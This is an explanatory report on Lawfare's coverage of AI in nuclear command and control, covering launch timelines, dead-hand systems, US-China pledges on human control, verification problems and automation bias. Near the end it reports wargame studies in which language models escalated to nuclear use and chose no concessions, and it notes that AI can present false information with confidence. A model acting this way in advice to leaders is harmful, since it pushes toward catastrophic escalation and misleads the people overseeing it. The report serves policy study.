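# Lawfare on AI and nuclear command, control and strategic stability

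## What is nuclear command and control, and what has Lawfare published about AI in it?

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems through which a country's leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send that decision to the forces that carry it out. In the United States, only the president can make that decision. The sensors, networks and command posts that support it are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Engineers built some automation into these systems during the Cold War, and officers, officials and scholars now disagree about how much further AI should extend that automation. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has published three essays, one research paper and two podcast interviews on the subject since 2023.

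Some estimates put American NC3 at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). One is an airborne command center in a modified Boeing 747 that dates from the 1970s. The Pentagon is replacing many of these systems, and the Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernization to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

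### From warning to launch

Suppose Russia fires missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the launches, and radars on the ground pick up the missiles as they approach. These sensors, together with the analysts who assess their data, make up early warning. The assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as detecting heat and bouncing radio waves off an object, so a fault that affects one kind of sensor is less likely to affect the other. The Pentagon calls this dual phenomenology.

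Officers alert the White House once the data indicate an attack with medium or high confidence, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). The Congressional Research Service describes the rest of the sequence. The president joins an emergency conference, where the defense secretary and top officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describe the possible attack and the options for responding. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if time allows, ask for another from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The president then proves his identity with codes from a card he carries and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, which prepares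 the weapons for launch.

The order doesn't require anyone else's agreement. Military leaders advise, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it. Officers don't have to obey an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

The flight time of the missiles sets the clock. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Falcone and colleagues set aside five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves 25 for detection, assessment, communication with the president and the decision. Some analysts whom the Congressional Research Service cites give the president less than ten of those minutes. The same subtraction for a submarine's missile leaves about ten minutes for everything. (A shorter figure, the two minutes in which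 an early-warning operator must judge an alarm, comes from an invented scene that opens the article by Falcone and colleagues, and is best read as an illustration.)

These limits apply only to a president who wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. The United States adopted that option, called launch under attack, in 1979 because planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the land-based Minuteman missiles and the command posts. A president can also wait, since missiles on submarines might survive the attack and bombers can leave their bases early. Falcone and colleagues also propose letting the president issue a delayed order, which he could cancel if the warning proved false. Defenders of prompt launch answer that having both options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

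Some nuclear decisions would not start with a warning of attack. Jack Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and that leaders in a slow crisis might have days or weeks to deliberate. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program. The range of timelines matters because the usual case for AI in nuclear command rests on speed, which is most useful in the one scenario where the president has only minutes.

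### Where AI could enter

The least disputed use of AI is maintenance. One of the two Lawfare interviews, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), gives the example of software that predicts when a valve will fail, so that a crew can replace it beforehand.

Early warning is a harder case. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, could help operators cope with a growing flow of satellite and radar data. But real missile attacks are so rare that engineers would have to train the software largely on simulated ones, and the quality of those simulations depends on the intelligence used to build them. Operators who once read the radar data directly may also now see only the software's conclusion about whether an attack is under way. That makes room for automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output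 without enough checking.

Decision support comes next on the path. This is software that sorts information or proposes options for a human decision-maker. Keating reports that its advocates want a system that picks out the important information and gives the president a list of possible responses. Keating says the decision would have to be made in 30 minutes or even less. But 30 minutes is the missile's flight time, and the president would have much less than that to decide, so the advocates' premise that time is short is stronger than Keating makes it sound.

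Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, ranks the ways AI could be given launch authority. The most extreme is a weapon that finds its own targets and fires without human approval. The next is a weapon that fires on its own after a person has locked in the target. Greene knew of no example of either.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal nuclear decision-making. That is hard to reconcile with testimony he quotes in the same article. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making. Perhaps Shanahan considers such tools to be outside the formal procedure. He worries more about AI entering indirectly, because it is spreading through the ordinary intelligence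 systems, conventional sensors and office software that all help inform leaders in a crisis. The people in the emergency conference might not know that a language model had shaped an assessment they were given.

This complicates the most common safeguard, a human in the loop, which means that a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The phrase means little until someone names the action. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Executing" covers the launch, but "informing" also includes warning and advice, where it is much less obvious what a person would be approving.

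### Deterrence and the dead hand

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Between nuclear powers, it works only if each can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being hit, which is called a second strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, write that this arrangement played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Nuclear powers hide missiles on submarines to protect their ability to retaliate, because an attacker cannot destroy submarines it cannot find.

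A government that lacks that confidence, and expects to lose its missiles in a first strike, has a reason to use them early. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Strategic stability is the wider condition in which nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first or to race for arms that would let them. AI could affect both without having any role in launching weapons, for instance by helping one side track the other's submarines.

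Surviving missiles are also of little use if nobody is left to order their launch. The Soviet Union addressed this problem with Perimeter, the historical example of a dead hand, a system meant to ensure retaliation, with little or no human input, after an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off. According to Greene, a person first had to switch Perimeter on. Its sensors then determined whether an attack had hit the country. If one had, the system checked with the top leadership, and if no reply came, a designated official became responsible for launching the missiles.

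So people activated Perimeter, people could answer its query, and a person took the last step. The Soviet designers automated the judgment that an attack had taken place and the transfer of responsibility once the leaders went silent. The term "dead hand" often suggests more automation than Greene describes in Perimeter. Keating uses it, with the Russian system as his model, for weapons that could launch automatically if the president were incapacitated. Goldstein and Salib imagine future versions that would fire by themselves unless someone sent a coded abort at regular intervals.

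### Lawfare and its six pieces

Lawfare is a non-profit publication that describes its subject as "Hard National Security Choices" and its analysis as non-partisan. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Lawfare's *Masthead* lists Benjamin Wittes, a senior fellow at Brookings, as editor in chief. He is also a founding editor, along with the law professors Robert Chesney of the University of Texas and Jack Goldsmith of Harvard. Contributors include Lawfare's own editors and correspondents, current and former officials, practicing lawyers, academics and journalists.

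In its *Editorial Guidelines*, Lawfare asks for legal or policy analysis, usually of 1,500 to 3,000 words, that treats opposing views fairly. It almost never runs op-eds, and authors keep the copyright. The guidelines don't cover how the editors choose among the people who submit articles.

All six pieces on AI and nuclear weapons appear under individuals' names and express those individuals' opinions, not Lawfare's as a publication. Some of them are Lawfare editors, however. The masthead lists Ashley Deeks and Peter Salib as contributing editors, and Scott R. Anderson and Kevin Frazier, who conducted the interviews, as senior editors. Noah Greene and Simon Goldstein are outside contributors, and Dan Hendrycks and Joshua Keating were podcast guests. The exact wording of the interviews should carry less weight than that of the essays, because the guests were speaking off the cuff and Lawfare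 warns that software produced the transcripts and may have introduced errors.

Lawfare published Greene's essay first, on March 1, 2023. He was then a project assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, where he worked on military AI in the United States, Russia and China. He asks whether the nuclear powers could agree to ban research and development of nuclear weapons that operate partly or wholly without human control.

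Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, published the research paper on March 27 of the same year. She was a deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, in 2021 and 2022. *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (Deeks, 2023) introduces the paper with a short summary. The paper covers national security AI in general. Deeks considers whether states could regulate it by international agreement, and whether nuclear arms control is a sensible model for doing so.

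Deeks narrowed the subject to nuclear command in *Too Much Too Soon*, an essay Lawfare published in the first days of December 2023. (The author's name and the week of publication come from Benjamin (2023), in *The Week That Was*, Lawfare's digest for December 8.) President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping had met that November without agreeing to keep autonomy out of nuclear command and control. Deeks asks why the American effort to reach such an agreement failed and what it would take to do better.

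Lawfare's next piece came more than a year later and dealt with the balance of power rather than the control of launches. *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) is a podcast interview released on March 20, 2025, and edited by Jen Patja. Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, interviews Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. Hendrycks had just written a paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the company Scale AI. He defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than the world's experts at virtually every intellectual task. He and Frazier discuss whether rival states would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects before any of them reached superintelligence, much as they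 deter nuclear attack.

Goldstein and Salib's essay followed six days later. Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong who previously worked at Hendrycks's center, and Salib teaches law at the University of Houston. Their essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They ask whether a country with AGI could disable another's nuclear arsenal and so escape retaliation.

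The most recent piece is Anderson's interview with Keating, from July 8, 2026. Anderson is a lawyer who once advised the State Department, and Keating covers foreign policy for the news site Vox, where he had spent months on a series about AI and nuclear weapons. They return to the human in the loop, and discuss how much that person's approval is worth when it is based on information supplied by AI. None of the contributors' published biographies mentions service in a nuclear force or command post. Keating's reporting partly makes up for this, since he had interviewed several former STRATCOM commanders and toured the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

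## Can nuclear powers be held to a promise that humans will decide on launch?

The Pentagon made the American promise in a single sentence of its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, apparently without much thought. Chris McGuire, who was at the White House in mid-2021, had suggested that the government rule out using AI to make nuclear decisions. In ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that defense officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the promise got into the review almost because the officials had bigger problems to deal with.

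So the Pentagon gave up nothing when it made the promise. Greene calls it a valuable first step but doubts that it would survive a change in circumstances. He argues that American planners feel no need for autonomous nuclear weapons now, partly because they don't see other nuclear powers building them. If rivals started building them, the only thing stopping the United States from doing the same would be a sentence in a policy document that a later administration could replace.

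### Greene's case for a ban

Greene wants the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to lead nuclear-armed states in negotiating a ban on research and development of semiautonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China would talk first, and Britain and France would join them at a summit once those three had shown enough interest.

Greene prefers a treaty because looser arrangements have achieved little. A UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and by early 2023 its members had agreed on only 11 guiding principles, which mostly refer back to existing agreements and which any state can abandon. He attributes this to self-interest, since states don't want to give up the advantage of adopting a technology first, or to be shut out of it after an enemy has adopted it.

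He cites as precedents the treaty that limited nuclear testing and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that in both cases the major powers decided that the danger of unrestrained development outweighed its benefits, and that they agreed despite the distrust that produced the Cuban missile crisis. He expects a ban on weapons outside full human control to attract more support than a general ban on nuclear weapons, since no state gains from an accidental nuclear war.

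Neither precedent fits very well. The 1963 test ban between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It left out underground tests, in part because the three governments could not agree on inspections. Research on launch software is harder to detect than an underground test. The NPT mainly restrains countries that have no nuclear weapons, whereas Greene asks the countries that have them to restrain themselves.

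He illustrates the danger with a story set in 2050. Russia and China have modernized their arsenals, and some nuclear powers now have semiautonomous and fully autonomous missiles. The Pentagon drops its pledge and invests in similar systems. North Korea, fearing that its leader, Kim Yo Jong, will be assassinated, deploys hypersonic nuclear missiles that can authorize their own launch when sensors detect the shockwave of an attack. Any of these weapons could malfunction.

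Greene's story only illustrates such a future and gives no reason to think it likely, but it does show that a government would want to automate a launch if it expected an enemy to kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same reason, and ChinaTalk describes part of its conversation with Vaddi and McGuire as explaining why Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated chain of command. Greene's plan might also fail to cover the most alarming weapon in his story, which belongs to North Korea. North Korea is not one of the five permanent members and might refuse to sign anything they negotiated.

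Greene says he wants to keep AI-enabled autonomy from ever entering nuclear command and control, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover early warning or decision support. The American pledge at least mentions actions critical to "informing" the president.

### Deeks and the pledge that failed in 2023

Deeks took almost the opposite view later the same month. She considers approaches modeled on nuclear arms control deeply flawed, and she expects rules for national security AI to develop as they have for hostile cyber operations, such as one state's sabotage of another's computers. States have found it very hard to agree on global rules for those operations. Close allies talk to one another, and each government sets most of its own limits. Governments respond to an adversary's perceived misuse with espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal charges. Deeks thinks rules for AI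 probably won't go much further than this without an international crisis.

She soon had a case to examine in the Biden-Xi meeting of November 2023. Shortly before the meeting, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two presidents were set to pledge to ban AI from the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and set up no formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top foreign affairs official.

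In *Too Much Too Soon*, her Lawfare essay on the meeting, Deeks gives several reasons why this was unsurprising. The two governments had apparently held few direct conversations about military AI, so even a non-binding statement was ambitious. The United States also had nothing new to offer, because it had already made the commitment in 2022 and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had repeated it the month of the meeting. Deeks also suggests, without evidence from the Chinese side, that China may have valued the proposal less because a rival made it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. Her last two reasons are low trust and the difficulty of checking whether either side kept its word.

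She also points out that China was not alone. In February 2023 the United States published a draft political declaration on military AI, a set of non-binding principles for other countries to endorse. The draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States had already made jointly with Britain and France. The United States removed that clause from the November 2023 version. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said many governments had welcomed the clause, but the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion and Washington didn't want the clause to become a "stumbling block".

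Deeks concludes that other states, too, were not prepared to keep autonomy out of their nuclear command systems. Jenkins's explanation doesn't quite support that, because she did not identify the objectors. Some of them may have had no nuclear weapons and disliked the clause for other reasons.

### What Biden and Xi said in 2024

A year later, in November 2024, the presidents did make a joint statement affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a Chinese version that is nearly identical but specifies human control "instead of AI".

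Sullivan, who had kept the talks going, says this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) describes Chinese officials as inherently skeptical of American proposals for reducing risk, which fits Deeks's account. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be separating itself from Russia by agreeing to it with the United States. Deeks had not mentioned this obstacle. Sullivan doesn't name the bodies, so it is unclear whether Russia had anything to do with the clause that disappeared in 2023.

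Officials from the two countries had met once in the meantime, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but thinks it helped the two sides identify the risks that needed more work.

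The statement by Biden and Xi covers much less than the American pledge of 2022, which extends to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, not to early warning, advice to leaders, the transmission of orders or the decision to stop. They didn't define human control, provide a way to check it or limit research. Their wording might even allow a dead hand, a system that launches automatically, since a leader who switched it on before a war could claim to have made the decision personally.

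Lin gives an example that would satisfy most of these promises. AI handles every step from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, which a president then approves. The president is the human in the loop, but knows only what the system has reported.

Even people who worked on the commitments read them narrowly. McGuire thinks it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of NC3 and says the president's decision to use nuclear weapons is what matters. He expects that AI would make many decisions once a nuclear war had started, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines that, decades from now, a president might approve a general plan and let autonomous weapons already in the region find their targets. He notes that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today. McGuire would still accept a firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable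 future, which is close to part of what Greene wants.

The statement also has little legal weight. Vaddi wouldn't call it an agreement, but he thinks that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting was a win by the standards of US-Chinese arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already thought the policy sensible, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it.

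### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump does not appear to have repeated the statement when he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Heritage Foundation (2026) lists the main points of the White House fact sheet, which include Iran, North Korea, trade and a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but not AI in nuclear command. Trump said that he and Xi had talked about nuclear arms control, but Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that the White House's account dealt mostly with economic ties. The two leaders also agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described as a way to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander discuss the summit and the 2024 statement in their July article but mention no reaffirmation.

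During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese account of the meeting includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks this recalls the 2024 statement, but the sentence is about AI in general and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. She classes the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, because they include no verification or enforcement.

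Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without one, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war, but weaker because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

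It also fails Vaddi's modest test, which is whether the same sentence appears in both sides' accounts. The Chinese account, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention its military use. Trump used the meeting to warn that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it is best read as one American official's description of a conversation.

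Other nuclear powers have promised less, or nothing that Lin records. He lists pledges by the United States, Britain, France and China, but none by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Sullivan's remark about multilateral bodies suggests that Russia's absence is deliberate. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons, and France joined the three-country commitment the following month. Vaddi remembers the allies as following the American lead, but both documents came out before the Pentagon's review that October.

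Governments have disavowed algorithms that launch weapons by themselves fairly easily, but have not formally committed to renouncing them, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The patchwork of nuclear treaties that Greene hoped to help rebuild has weakened further since he wrote. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT review conference that spring ended without a consensus document.

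On the whole, Deeks has the better record. She expected unilateral pledges and arrangements among small groups, and that is what exists. She thought more talks would help, and a year of them produced the 2024 statement. She also warned that a shared view on keeping autonomy out of nuclear command might take a while, and so far the two countries have agreed only about the final launch decision.

Deeks's explanation of the 2023 failure has held up less well. In 2024 the United States again offered no new concession, trust was still low and nobody had solved verification, yet China agreed to the sentence. Those obstacles may still block a treaty. Deeks also expected cooperation mainly among like-minded states and thought a wider agreement would need a crisis, but two rivals made the most important statement so far without a crisis.

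Greene's proposal has made no progress, and his warning about the American pledge is untested, because no one has yet seen what the United States would do if a rival fielded an autonomous nuclear weapon. The closest case may be Poseidon, Russia's unmanned nuclear torpedo, which McGuire says has worried American officials partly because of the risk of accidental use.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

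Lin explains that arms control is a poor model here because, for most of its history, each side could see what the other had promised to limit. Satellites photographed submarines and missile silos under construction, and observers could watch missile tests. Satellites can't observe work on AI, which happens indoors, much of it in civilian companies.

Inspectors on the ground would not do much better. They cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code actually running on it, and a determined cheat could disguise its purpose. Machine learning makes inspection harder. As Lin explains elsewhere in the same article, a trained system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally can't translate into rules they understand. An inspector could have a complete copy of a warning system and still not know how it would respond to an unusual signal. The host could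 also install different software after the inspector leaves.

Sullivan raises the same problem when he contrasts counting warheads with counting algorithms. He adds that inspectors have long experience of telling nuclear power from nuclear weapons, but a single AI model can serve both scientific research and warfare. A country that gave up such a model would also lose its civilian benefits. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that nations should not rely on one. He lists Michael Depp's Lawfare essay *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) among the works that make the comparison with arms control.

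Perry World House is more hopeful. It argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete in months. It adds that because much of AI comes from the commercial world, its testing standards are already partly public, and negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programs. These are good answers to the complaint that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, but they don't give one government a way to check what is running on another's classified network.

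How much verification matters depends on the promise. Most leaders don't want to hand over the power to start a nuclear war, so they have little reason to break a pledge to keep it. Verification becomes essential where a country could gain by cheating, as it might from faster warning, better targeting or a secret "dead hand" system for automatic retaliation. This helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree that humans should control the launch decision, and why the same approach probably won't extend to the systems that inform it.

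### Proposals to make the promise operational

Lin would rely on self-restraint instead. He suggests that governments prefer uses of AI where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, there is a clear right answer to check it against, and the rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails. Maintenance fits these criteria well, but recommending a course of action to a commander fits them badly because it involves judgments, such as what an enemy intends, that nobody can check in advance.

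Others still want agreements between states. Kimball (2026), who writes for the Arms Control Association, argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the human-in-the-loop principle has no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms, and that both diplomacy and legislation are lagging. He wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control. He also wants automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use, and independent audits. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026), an article in the association's magazine, also calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

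Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, a joint effort by American and Chinese experts, proposes steps the two countries could take on acceptable military uses of AI. It builds on the 2024 statement, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). One danger is that an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide what the other government has done. The incident channel agreed in September could help in such a case if officials on both sides answered quickly enough.

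Lin's objection applies to Kimball's audits. A country could let its own cleared auditors examine its nuclear software. They might catch mistakes, but a rival would have no reason to believe their results. Foreign auditors would be more convincing, but no nuclear power is likely to let them into its command network.

Nuclear powers could reduce some of the danger without inspecting any software. Kimball also wants them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and Lin notes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch them on warning of an attack. That would remove much of the pressure to automate warning and advice. Satellites can count silos, so a rival could check at least that part of the agreement.

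## Does a human in the loop protect against errors in AI warnings and advice?

In 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that decision is the last step of a long process. In an interview with Anderson, Keating asks how reassuring a human finger on the button is if that person gets all their information from AI. If that information were wrong, a president could be free to refuse to launch and still see no reason to.

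Keating discusses two kinds of software. One sorts satellite and radar data to tell missiles from everything else. The other summarizes intelligence or proposes options, and is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. He switches freely between the two, but they fail in different ways. The famous false alarms of the Cold War are relevant to the first kind, and most of the recent experiments are relevant to the second.

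### Warnings that people doubted

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, saw indications that five American missiles would land in perhaps 20 minutes. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, since five missiles would provoke retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces, and he decided not to recommend a counterstrike. In Keating's slightly different version, Petrov didn't notify Moscow and waited a few minutes to see whether the warning would be corrected. In both accounts, he weighed what the sensors showed against what he knew about war.

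Keating's other example is Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. Someone woke him at night to tell him that Soviet submarines off the West Coast had launched missiles, and he waited a few minutes instead of waking Carter. Most accounts place the call in 1979, though Keating gives no date. Keating also doesn't explain what caused the false warning, so the example shows less than Petrov's about which errors a person can catch.

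Accurate data can still be dangerous if people misinterpret them. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, NATO forces put dummy warheads on aircraft. Soviet intelligence couldn't tell that they were fake, and the Soviet Union readied real ones. American intelligence correctly detected the Soviet preparations. Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general, understood what the Soviets were reacting to and advised against arming American aircraft in response.

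Brookings suspects that an AI trained on the doctrines of the time might have chosen war in such cases, but concedes that a very good one might have shown more restraint than some people. Nobody can settle this now. The cases are also a biased sample, because people retell the ones in which human doubt prevented disaster. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, mention one in which it led to disaster. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

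### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Petrov's reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and that a warning system catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over a million days it would produce about one real alarm and ten false ones, so only about 9% of alarms would be real. An officer who had heard that the system was 99.9% accurate might assume that most alarms were real.

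Catching more attacks would barely change this figure, which would still be about 9% if the system caught every one. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 50%.

A second sensor helps far more, provided its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates, both sensors would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days, and an alarm from both would be real more than 99.9% of the time. This is why the Pentagon wants warnings from two physically different sources. But if both sensors fed a single AI model that misread the combined data on one day in 100,000, the chance that an alarm was real would fall back to about 9%.

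How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on what was happening before it. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand on a given day, and an alarm from the original system would then be real about 99% of the time. Infrared satellites can't measure that prior chance, and estimating it is perhaps the most useful thing a person adds. Keating's worry, stated more precisely, is that if officials also get their picture of the crisis from AI, their estimate is no longer an independent check on the alarm.

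### Trust under time pressure

Doubting an alarm takes time, and leaders already have little of it. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to maneuver around sensors and defenses, could leave them fewer than ten minutes to decide, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and the government had time to discard them.

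Opaque reasoning makes the shortage worse. Keating points out that even the designers of language models don't always understand why the models give the answers they do. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, add that today's AI can present false information with confidence. An officer could check the answer against the raw sensor data, but then the software might not have saved any time.

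If officers can't check an AI's warnings or advice, they have to decide how much to trust them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Keating is a little more hopeful because of a study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

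Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

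The cadets were harder to mislead than the public, but they were no better at accepting good advice. They failed to switch after correct advice in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. Some who didn't switch may have been confident in their first answer.

Keating implies that a course on AI made the difference, but the researchers didn't test that. The cadets also had military training, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) only that the results suggest training against automation bias could work.

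Cadets in the study, however, changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. That is sensible with aircraft, but no one can test a warning system on real nuclear attacks, so "extensively tested" would mean much less for such a system. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People might therefore find it hardest to doubt a warning system that had been right for 20 years, even when it was wrong.

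Human approval can also fail for simpler reasons. On February 28, 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) presents the strike as an example of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Keating is more careful. He says outdated information apparently marked the school as a military target, but he leaves open whether AI helped select it. If he is right about the information, the people involved failed to catch an error that could have happened without AI.

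### AI advice in simulated crises

Scarce data is mainly a problem for AI advice, not AI warnings. Countries test missiles, so detection software can at least learn what a launch looks like. But there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. As Keating notes, a language model asked what to do in such a war has to draw on exercises, theory and books, including those of Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn.

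Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the training data leans toward escalation. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. The explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can say how a model weighs these influences.

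Keating says that in recent studies language models tended to be more hawkish than human players. The best-known experiment, in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had no human players, so it can't support the comparison. Payne, of King's College London, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

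In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and in 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, an accident rule that sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one changed GPT-5.2's choice to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

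The rules probably explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that held back therefore tended to lose territory, and the models had no families or cities at risk. Payne acknowledges that the victory conditions were artificial and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings.

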